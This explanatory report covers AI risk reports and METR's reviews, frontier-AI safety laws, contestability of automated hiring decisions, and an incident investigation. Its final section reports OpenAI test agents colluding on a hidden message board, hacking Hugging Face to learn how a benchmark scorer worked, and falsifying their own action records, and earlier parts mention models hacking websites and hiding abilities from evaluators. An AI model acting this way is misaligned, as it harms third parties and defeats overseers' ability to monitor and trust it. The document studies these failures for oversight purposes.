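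The total risk is the sum of the three products. An error in any factor changes its product by the same proportion, so if safeguards fail to prevent 40% of the harm rather than the 4% the company estimated, that part of the risk is ten times larger. The report supports its estimates with eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to plan and act without being noticed) and that the company has considered enough ways for things to go wrong.

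thezvi accepts the formula but doubts that it helps much, because nobody knows how to measure its parts. A greater difficulty is that the claims depend on each other. If models were better at hiding their actions than Anthropic believes, it would be more likely to have missed misalignment in testing and also less likely to catch the consequences. thezvi notes that the risk report acknowledges this weakness.

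There was also reason to doubt the monitoring. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, thezvi writes, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only during a retrospective review that followed similar trouble at OpenAI. The risk report, which covers models as they stood on 15 July 2026, concluded overall that the risk from misalignment was low.

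### METR's review of the claim

METR published its review of this conclusion, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), in October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept all their conclusions.

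The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well. They described the risk report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made the reviewers think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

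Relying on models' limited capabilities makes sense because the evidence for them is better. To carry out sabotage unnoticed for months, a model would have to plan secretly and avoid visible mistakes. Evaluators can test whether models are able to do this, though a model that hides its abilities could mislead them. Showing that a model wouldn't attempt sabotage is harder, because it may behave well only when it recognises a test. Monitoring records are also limited evidence, since they contain only the incidents that someone caught.

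The drawback is that capabilities keep improving, so an argument that July's models couldn't cause a catastrophe gives little assurance about the following summer's models, even if the safeguards and monitoring don't change. Anthropic's policy accounts for this. It allows an early safety case to depend heavily on capability limits, but the developer is expected to add other evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

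METR has sometimes been less satisfied. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic prepared changes to the report. So outside review can improve the reasoning in these documents even when the reviewer has no power over the release.

The reviewers' access also improved. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to get access similar to an employee's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used extensive internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated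 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers can check only part of this work. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about acceleration freely, but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR describes the redacted evidence in general terms. The October review had no redactions, but the reviewers had seen far less evidence.

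### How the framework became a legal duty

A voluntary framework works only as long as the company is willing to follow it. Legislators have responded by legally requiring developers to write a framework and follow it.

| Rule | What it requires of large developers | Outside check | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | No compulsory audit | Since January 2026 |
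| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | No compulsory audit | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same | An annual independent audit | Framework and audits from January 2028 |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Write a framework, follow it and send it to the AI Office | Independent evaluators in many cases, plus supervision by the AI Office | Voluntary, but the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act duties behind it since August 2026 |

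SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must have a framework that explains how they set their thresholds, use outside assessors, protect unreleased models and manage the risks of internal use. They must also send the state regular summaries of those internal risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

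In 2025, New York's legislature first passed a stricter rule that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have found a release unlawful even if the company had fully followed its framework. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act after agreeing amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the Act much closer to SB 53.

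The EU code has stricter requirements for what a framework contains. Signatories must define levels of risk, decide in advance what they would accept, and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. At least once a year, they must assess whether the framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A signatory can use the code to show that it meets this duty, but the Commission doesn't have to accept the company's assessment of its own framework.

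The framework a company writes to comply with the law may also be a different document from the one it advertises. Anthropic says it handles requirements such as SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in separate compliance frameworks. Someone checking whether Anthropic broke the law would have to compare its conduct with those frameworks, and might learn little about whether it followed its Responsible Scaling Policy.

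### What the Illinois audit covers

Illinois legislators added an outside auditor in SB 315, which creates the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Senate approved the bill by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it unamended by 110 to 0 on 27 May 2026, according to the bill tracker LegiScan's page *IL SB0315*.

Section 10 lists ten subjects that a framework must describe. They include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, reviews before release or extensive internal use, outside assessments, security for unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. From 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, a company must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the section.

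Because the section requires a company to "comply with" its framework, the audit covers conduct as well as paperwork. For example, if the framework requires a safety committee to see test results before every major internal deployment, the auditor would need to look for the committee's minutes and compare their dates with when staff started using the model. The audit also covers the reports that a company must publish with new models, its summaries of internal risk, and a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't cover the duties to report safety incidents or protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

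The auditor must report whether the company "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend better ways to ensure compliance. The Act doesn't define "substantially". An auditor might reasonably call skipping one of 40 required tests a minor lapse, unless the skipped test was for biological weapons.

The report must also assess in detail the company's internal controls, which are its means of making sure that people follow its rules. The assessment includes whether the company has designated and empowered senior staff to carry out these controls. For example, an auditor could find that a safety officer approved every release as the framework required, but had no authority to refuse one. This part of the audit resembles an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, except that the Illinois auditor may recommend specific solutions.

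The company must let the auditor see unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The Act is less clear about whether state officials can see the redacted parts. One provision gives them access to the report "with redactions", but another exempts unredacted copies they hold from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests the drafters expected officials to have some.

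A company that does not have the audit, or that violates the framework, can be fined up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, with annual revenue just above $500 million, a $3 million fine is about 0.6% of that revenue.

### A weak framework, faithfully followed

Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards against cyberattacks only when a model can shut down a whole country's electricity supply without human help. The developer tests every model for this, keeps excellent records and releases a model that can break into most company networks. An auditor in Illinois would probably have to conclude that the developer had substantially complied with its framework.

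The Act's wording fits better with the reading that the framework complies. The Act requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" its thresholds, and a clear description of a poor approach is still a description. An auditor whose job is to test compliance may therefore be reluctant to fail a company for a decision that the law leaves to it. It could be argued that the framework breaks the law, because section 10 refers to thresholds for identifying capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". The Act's definition of that risk includes some cyberattacks that cause more than $1 billion in damage, and a threshold that ignores every attack smaller than a national blackout would miss many of these.

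Supporters of these laws can reply that weak frameworks will be public. Researchers, journalists and customers can compare companies' thresholds, and employees can point to the framework when managers want to ignore it. The ban on misleading statements also makes it risky for a company with a weak framework to boast about its safety. This argument works best when the thresholds are specific enough to compare, but few outsiders can tell whether a phrase such as "significantly help" sets a high or low threshold.

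Critics reply that penalties for breaking a framework encourage companies to promise less. thezvi asks whether Anthropic softened its policy to avoid violating SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Anthropic attributes the change to the problem of acting alone, and its use of separate compliance documents makes the suspicion harder to test. Every developer has this incentive, though, because a promise to run 20 tests before each release is much easier to violate than a promise to run "appropriate" tests.

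A company can also change its framework when a threshold becomes inconvenient. Under SB 315, it has 30 days to publish a material change and a justification. An auditor could detect that a company moved a threshold a week before a model would have crossed it, but the law doesn't forbid the change. Anthropic's August risk report lists updated thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. thezvi considers the new wording on research acceptable but worries that the new biological threshold depends only on whether a model can replace scarce experts. He also expects developers to rewrite thresholds when a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless. Some changes are sensible, since the first drafts were guesses about technology that didn't yet exist.

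A better solution is to separate the two judgements openly. Anthropic's policy partly does this. It provides for outside reviewers to comment on the reasoning and level of risk in its risk reports, and for a roughly annual third-party review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The Illinois audit is closer to the procedural review. Its list of required contents is a minimum, so an auditor with the right expertise could add an opinion on whether the thresholds make sense. An auditor without that expertise should at least state that a finding of compliance is not evidence that the thresholds make sense.

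Some proposals would give outside bodies more responsibility for the criteria. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models against safety standards, with some legal protection for certified developers. Virginia legislators considered a similar independent verification scheme in HB 797. A developer couldn't then pass simply by following its own weak rules, but it might look for the certifier with the easiest ones. California's AB 1405, in its 2025 text, would require auditors to enrol with the state before performing legally required AI audits and would let the public report their misconduct.

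## How is a single automated decision about a person evaluated?

A reviewer may ask whether an automated decision was correct, whether the organisation reached it lawfully, or whether the system's decisions are fair across everyone it assesses. In the running example, the tool scored an applicant 54 and the employer hid everyone who scored below 60. The rejection was incorrect if the applicant would have done the job well. It was unlawful if, for example, the employer had no legal ground for letting software reject people. The tool's decisions are unfair overall if it turns down women much more often than men for no good reason.

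An employer can obey every law and still reject its best candidate, because nobody can predict perfectly how people will do in a job. A hiring tool can also reject the same share of men and women while picking the wrong people from both groups.

### When is a rejection wrong?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give a precise answer, mainly using loans and exam cheating as examples. Applied to hiring, let *y* be 1 if the applicant would do the job well and 0 if not. Let *x* be the true facts about the applicant that the tool considers, *p*(*x*) the real chance that someone with those facts would do well, and *τ* the employer's cut-off. There are then three decisions to compare:

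- The decision that matches the truth: interview if *y* = 1
- The best decision on those facts: interview if *p*(*x*) > *τ*
- The actual decision: interview if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*

Here *p̂* is the model's estimate of *p*, and *x̃* is what the tool recorded about the applicant. If the score is a percentage chance of doing well, the tool compared 0.54 with 0.60.

A decision to reject an applicant can be wrong for several reasons. The tool may have recorded the wrong facts, for example by scrambling the dates on a CV. The model may have made a poor estimate from the right facts. Or the estimate may have been accurate, but the applicant would have done well anyway. An employer that rejects 100 people who each have a true 54% chance of doing well will turn away about 54 good employees, even though it applied its own rule properly every time.

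Freiesleben and colleagues also ask what evidence should persuade an organisation to reverse a decision by its own standards. The simplest kind is evidence that the data was incorrect. If the applicant's corrected CV scores 66, the organisation has to reverse the rejection. Another kind is disagreement between equally good models. If the vendor had four equally accurate models and two of them would have scored the applicant above 60, the rejection depended on an arbitrary choice of model. The strongest kind is decisive information that the tool didn't use, such as two years of excellent reviews in the same job at another branch.

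An applicant who can see their CV as the screening tool read it can find scrambled dates without help, but needs the vendor's cooperation to find out whether another model would have given a higher score.

### The EU limit on decisions by machine alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example. Bristows' law firm note *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats the article as a prohibition in principle, so an applicant doesn't have to object for it to apply.

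Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. For the intervention to be more than a formality, the reviewer needs the authority to change the result.

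A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The CJEU dealt with a version of this problem in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the lender had made the decision.

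The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe OQ no explanation, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. The Court did not rule that OQ should have received the loan. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, it left the German court to decide whether the score had played a determining role, whether an exception applied, and whether SCHUFA had met the conditions for lawful automated decisions.

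In the running example, no recruiter sees applications that score below 60, so the decision is automated on any interpretation. The SCHUFA judgment would matter more if recruiters could see every application but almost never interviewed anyone who scored below 60. If they interviewed 3 of 2,000 such applicants, the employer would struggle to argue that the score was only one consideration. The applicant would normally bring the claim against the employer, because a vendor usually processes CVs on the employer's behalf, whereas SCHUFA calculates scores as its own business.

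### What counts as an explanation

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, and about the significance and likely consequences of those decisions. The SCHUFA ruling didn't settle how much information they must be given, as law firm Arthur Cox's briefing *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out. The Court answered that question in February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month.

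An Austrian operator refused a contract to a customer known as CK after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was in fact good, according to Recent ECL's *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer law blog. She complained to the data protection authority, and the dispute reached the Administrative Court of Vienna, which asked the CJEU what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

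The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) states that the explanation must enable the person to "understand and challenge the automated decision". The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog essay on the ruling, notes that handing over the algorithm or describing every step of the calculation isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand either. The Court suggested that a company could instead explain how much the result would have changed with different data.

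A useful reply to the rejected applicant might say that the tool counted 14 months of relevant experience in the CV, that this was the main reason for the score of 54, and that three years would have raised it to 63. An applicant with four years of experience would see that the tool had misread the CV. A reply that the employer "uses AI to match skills and experience to the role" would be true of almost any hiring tool and give the applicant nothing to dispute.

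Companies can't withhold information simply by calling it a trade secret. Arthur Cox explains that they must give the disputed material to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see. This matters for a vendor that regards its instructions to the model as its main asset.

The employer normally has a month to answer a request and can extend this by two months in complex cases. If it refuses or gives a poor answer, the applicant can complain to a data protection authority or go to court. The authority can order the employer to reply or to stop the processing, and can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A court can award compensation for damage. On the same day as SCHUFA, the CJEU ruled that courts can fully review such an authority's decisions. A successful challenge usually leads to a person reviewing the application properly,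 but doesn't normally get the applicant the job.

### Article 86 and its uncertain start

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer makes "on the basis of" the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

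Article 86 covers some decisions that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may miss. Suppose a recruiter reads every CV, considers the software's scores along with other factors, and rejects an applicant. The software didn't decide alone, but the rejection was partly based on its output. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it fills gaps in the GDPR. It doesn't give the applicant a right to have the rejection reconsidered.

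It is hard to say when Article 86 starts to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus left the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 unchanged, except for provisions with their own dates. Article 86 has no separate date in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, so on a literal reading it already applies.

However, the right applies only if the system is high-risk, and the classification rules for Annex III systems don't apply until 2 December 2027. The exemption for systems already on the market before that date also covers employers that use them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* doesn't mention Article 86. An applicant could cite the article today, but an employer could reasonably argue that it doesn't have to comply yet. Until a court settles the point, the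 GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

### Credit refusals in America and Europe

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before machine learning became common. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses credit, it must send an **adverse action notice** that gives the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant how to obtain them. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

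The reasons can still be very short. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help, and it allows a lender to name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. A lender could therefore list "length of employment" without saying how many years it wanted.

If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the notice to name the agency that supplied the report and to tell the applicant about the right to a free copy and the right to dispute errors. The agency must investigate a dispute, usually within 30 days. An American employer that rejects someone because of a background report from an outside agency has similar duties.

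Neither law requires the lender to have a person reconsider the application, though applicants can sue for violations. The main advantage over the EU system is that applicants receive the notice without having to request it. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people have to suspect that something went wrong, know about the right and write to the company.

Since 20 November 2026, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive has let borrowers ask for human intervention, a clear explanation and a review of both the credit assessment and the decision. SmarterArticles notes that automated processing only has to be "involved" in the assessment for these rights to apply, so borrowers don't need to prove that a machine decided alone.

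| Route | What triggers it | What the person learns | Who reviews the case | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A significant decision made by software alone, or by people who rely heavily on its score | Which data the organisation used and how, on request | Someone at the organisation, then a data protection authority or court | Reconsideration, an order, a fine or compensation |
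| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on the output of most Annex III systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, on request | The article provides for no review | An explanation |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | A credit assessment that involves automated processing | The logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision, on request | The lender | A new assessment or decision |
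| US credit law | A refusal of credit | The main reasons, or how to get them | The credit agency, if the person disputes its data; a court, if the person sues | A corrected report or damages |

### Measuring the pattern under Local Law 144

An applicant can't learn from any of these routes whether the tool treats groups differently, because a single rejection can't show that, even with a perfect explanation. New York City takes a statistical approach in Local Law 144, one of the first laws in the world to require independent bias audits of algorithmic systems, according to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*.

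New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that employers use to assess candidates for jobs or promotion. According to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*, an employer must commission an independent bias audit each year, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates at least 10 business days before it uses the tool. The notice must explain how to request another selection process if one is available, but the city's rules don't require employers to offer one. The city has enforced the law since July 2023, with penalties that start at $500.

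The audit's central figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. Suppose the tool selects 40 of 100 applicants in group A and 27 of 90 in group B:

Group A: 40 ÷ 100 = 0.40

Group B: 27 ÷ 90 = 0.30

Impact ratio for group B: 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75

The auditor calculates these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratios but sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might well face a claim under discrimination law. US federal guidelines from 1978 introduced a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.80, such as 0.75, is a warning sign.

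The ratio is also quite unstable with numbers this small. If the tool had selected two more people from group B, the ratio would have been 0.81. If both groups had the same underlying chance of selection, a gap at least this large would still appear about 15% of the time. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the ratio would still be 0.75, but a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Readers of the published summary should therefore look at the number of applicants as well as the ratio.

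The ratio can't show whether any particular rejection was right. To match group A's selection rate, the tool would have had to select 36 people from group B, nine more than it did. The calculation doesn't show which nine of the 63 rejected applicants those should have been, or whether all nine would have been suitable. A ratio of 1.00 wouldn't show that the tool was working properly either, because if it scrambled a tenth of the CVs in each group, it could reject many good applicants without changing the ratio.

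For tools that produce scores, the city's rules let an auditor compare how often each group scores above the median for the whole sample. This comparison can miss a gap at the employer's cut-off. If the median is 70 and the cut-off is 60, two groups could be equally likely to score above 70 while many more people in one of them fall just below 60 and never reach a recruiter.

### Few audits and weak enforcement

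For *Null Compliance* (2024), the first large check of compliance, Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and the city's rules cover a tool only if its output replaces human judgement, overrides it or counts for more than any other criterion. Employers decide for themselves whether this describes their tool. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law, which the researchers called "null compliance".

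In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144. The auditors called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The auditors found 17 at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide.

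The agency also relied on complaints, but it received only two about these tools in the two years to mid-2025. This is weak evidence that applicants were content. The Comptroller explained in a newsletter reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) that applicants often didn't know a tool had screened them, and that the agency had trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing. Employers who ignored the law most completely were therefore the least likely to attract a complaint.

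Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the audit made 13 recommendations and the agency committed to adopting most of them. In early 2026, lawyers and compliance advisers were predicting stricter enforcement and telling employers to prepare for it, but they did not describe any actual cases.

### How Robodebt survived its own appeals

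Robodebt, an Australian government scheme, shows why correcting individual decisions may not be enough. From 2015 to 2019, it used automated calculations to claim that people had been overpaid welfare benefits. It involved no machine learning, and the fault was in simple arithmetic.

Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income for longer periods, often a whole year. When people didn't supply payslips, the scheme spread their income evenly across the period. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. The scheme would divide the income over 26 fortnights, treat the person as having earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming benefits, and demand money back.

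Some people appealed and won. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income alone couldn't prove a debt. His reasoning applied to every debt calculated this way, but the decision bound the government only in that case. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, and the government didn't appeal to the next level, where a ruling would have been public. The government accepted the result for the person who had appealed and kept sending similar demands to others.

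The government gave up the method in November 2019, when a challenge by one recipient, Deanna Amato, reached the Federal Court. In 2021, a judge of that court found that the scheme had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023, a royal commission recommended publishing welfare tribunal decisions that involve important points of law, so that a ruling like Carney's would be harder to ignore.

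A private employer could repeat the mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose the rejected applicant proves that the tool misread their two-column CV, and the employer arranges an interview. Unless someone also checks the other two-column CVs, applicants who had the same problem but didn't complain stay rejected. To prevent this, an organisation has to record why it reversed each decision and assign someone to check whether the same fault affected other people.

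### Why review single decisions at all?

Reviewing single decisions is the only kind of evaluation that can provide a remedy for the person affected. It can consider facts that no test set would contain, such as the applicant's reviews from another branch. It can also change the law for everyone else. The Court's interpretation of Article 22 came from a dispute over one loan, and its interpretation of Article 15 came from a dispute over one phone contract.

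Reviewing decisions takes considerable staff time if many people use the right. An employer that rejects 20,000 applicants a year and spends 20 minutes reviewing each rejection would need about 6,700 hours, or roughly four full-time staff. In practice, few people complain, which keeps the workload down but leaves most errors uncorrected. If 400 of those rejections were wrong and one in a hundred of the wrongly rejected applicants complained, the employer would correct four errors.

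People also need an explanation they can use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites an older argument by Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale that even an accurate account of what influenced a decision isn't meaningful if the person can't use it to contest or correct the result. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse, which helps someone get a better decision next time, from contestability, which provides grounds for revoking the decision already made. Telling a job applicant that one more internship would have got them an interview may help with future applications, but it gives them little reason to think the rejection was a mistake.

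A **counterfactual explanation** of this kind, which describes a change that would have altered the result, can show that something is wrong without showing which result is wrong. Suppose the applicant learns that the same CV without the line about chess would have scored 61. A hobby shouldn't matter for this job, so the tool has probably scored one of the two versions wrongly, but the wrong score might be the 61. Freiesleben and colleagues show that several common explanation methods have this limit. Even combined with sensible intuitions about who should be treated alike, these methods can show that the model makes mistakes about similar people, but not that it made one about this person.

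A further problem with language models is that the reasons they give may not be the ones that produced the score. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by giving models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. The models in that study are now old, but the hiring tool would still need a similar check because a model also generates its few lines of reasons.

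A reviewer can test such reasons by running the tool again. If the stated reason was a lack of experience, the reviewer can add three years to the CV and see whether the score rises. Huang and Grote propose letting the people affected run similar tests, with a limited number of tries each. An applicant could then enter the correct dates and see whether the score passes 60. These tests work only if the employer has kept the CV as the model received it, along with the model version and the vendor's instructions. If the vendor has since replaced the model, a new score of 66 might only show that the new model gives higher scores.

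## What does investigating an incident reveal that testing does not?

Investigating an incident shows what an AI system did under real conditions, which control failed to stop it, and how long it took anyone to notice. A tester chooses the conditions in advance and usually learns only about the behaviour the test was designed to record.

In the running example, the vendor's update scrambled the dates on two-column CVs for nine days. An investigator would look for information that a test of the language model would not reveal: when the update went live, which CVs it affected, what happened to those applicants and why the vendor's checks missed the error. The release test may have included no two-column CVs. An alarm for sudden changes in the average score might also have missed the error, because if one CV in ten has two columns and each lost 15 points, the average fell by only 1.5 points.

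### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. Hundreds of the agents instead broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August.

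OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Many had impossible tasks, because an estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Some of these agents looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave each other messages on a service they shared. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which began on 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access two days later.

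METR concluded that the agents wanted data held by Hugging Face more to learn how the automated scorer worked than to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the hidden strings without breaking into anything. But they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for using the wrong method. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the strings would have passed.

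The agents recognised that the attack was outside their tasks. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating, and because they tended to help their peers.

ExploitGym would have recorded only whether each agent passed or failed, but the investigation also showed what the agents could do as a group. METR judged that they reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Someone could design a test for such cooperation, but only if they had already thought of the possibility.

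### Which control failed?

OpenAI had switched off its filters against cyberattacks for the test. This left isolation as one of the main protections, and it failed. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the guardrails on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. Monitoring was also slow. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI noticed the activity only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted.

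People disagree about how much to blame the models. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many incidents of this kind. In the same article, Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, said the causes were both weak controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected. What needs fixing depends on the cause. Better isolation would close this route, but agents that will attack a stranger's computers to pass a test may do it again wherever they find another gap.

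### What METR could and couldn't see

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke to nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited written reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

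OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they could show how the attack unfolded but were poor evidence of how many agents used the board without joining in. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a larger set based on which agents had used the board. METR then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their senders, and estimated that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

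OpenAI also set the investigation's scope, which covered 26 June to 13 July and seven agreed questions. It excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July, but both were outside METR's scope. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a much broader inquiry that METR would like, which would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and might take months.

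OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general terms of the work. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report said so. It also admitted that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its findings, but the report's tone is probably somewhat gentle.

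The evidence also had problems. The agents had studied how to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some false entries. The ones METR found were all small, obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that around 5% of the agents in the attack had used. METR found that its AI analysts made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about.

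METR also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. METR had a plausible account of how impossible tasks led to the attack, but it could not check that account on this model as a tester could, by giving solvable tasks to one group of agents and impossible tasks to another and comparing the results.

A commenter on a copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggested making such access compulsory for serious incidents. METR got more data each time it asked, but it depended on OpenAI's goodwill throughout.

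### What must a developer report?

A reporting duty has a trigger, a deadline and a recipient. The trigger matters most, because a short deadline is useless if the event doesn't have to be reported.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Death or injury from a loss of control or from tampering with or stealing a model's weights; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by its model | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State officials |
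| California SB 53 | Much the same | 15 days, or 24 hours if the risk is imminent | State officials |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | 72 hours | State officials |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure | Market surveillance authority |
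| EU code of practice, most capable models | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| OpenAI's voluntary framework | Misaligned behaviour, even if its significance is uncertain | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases | The public |

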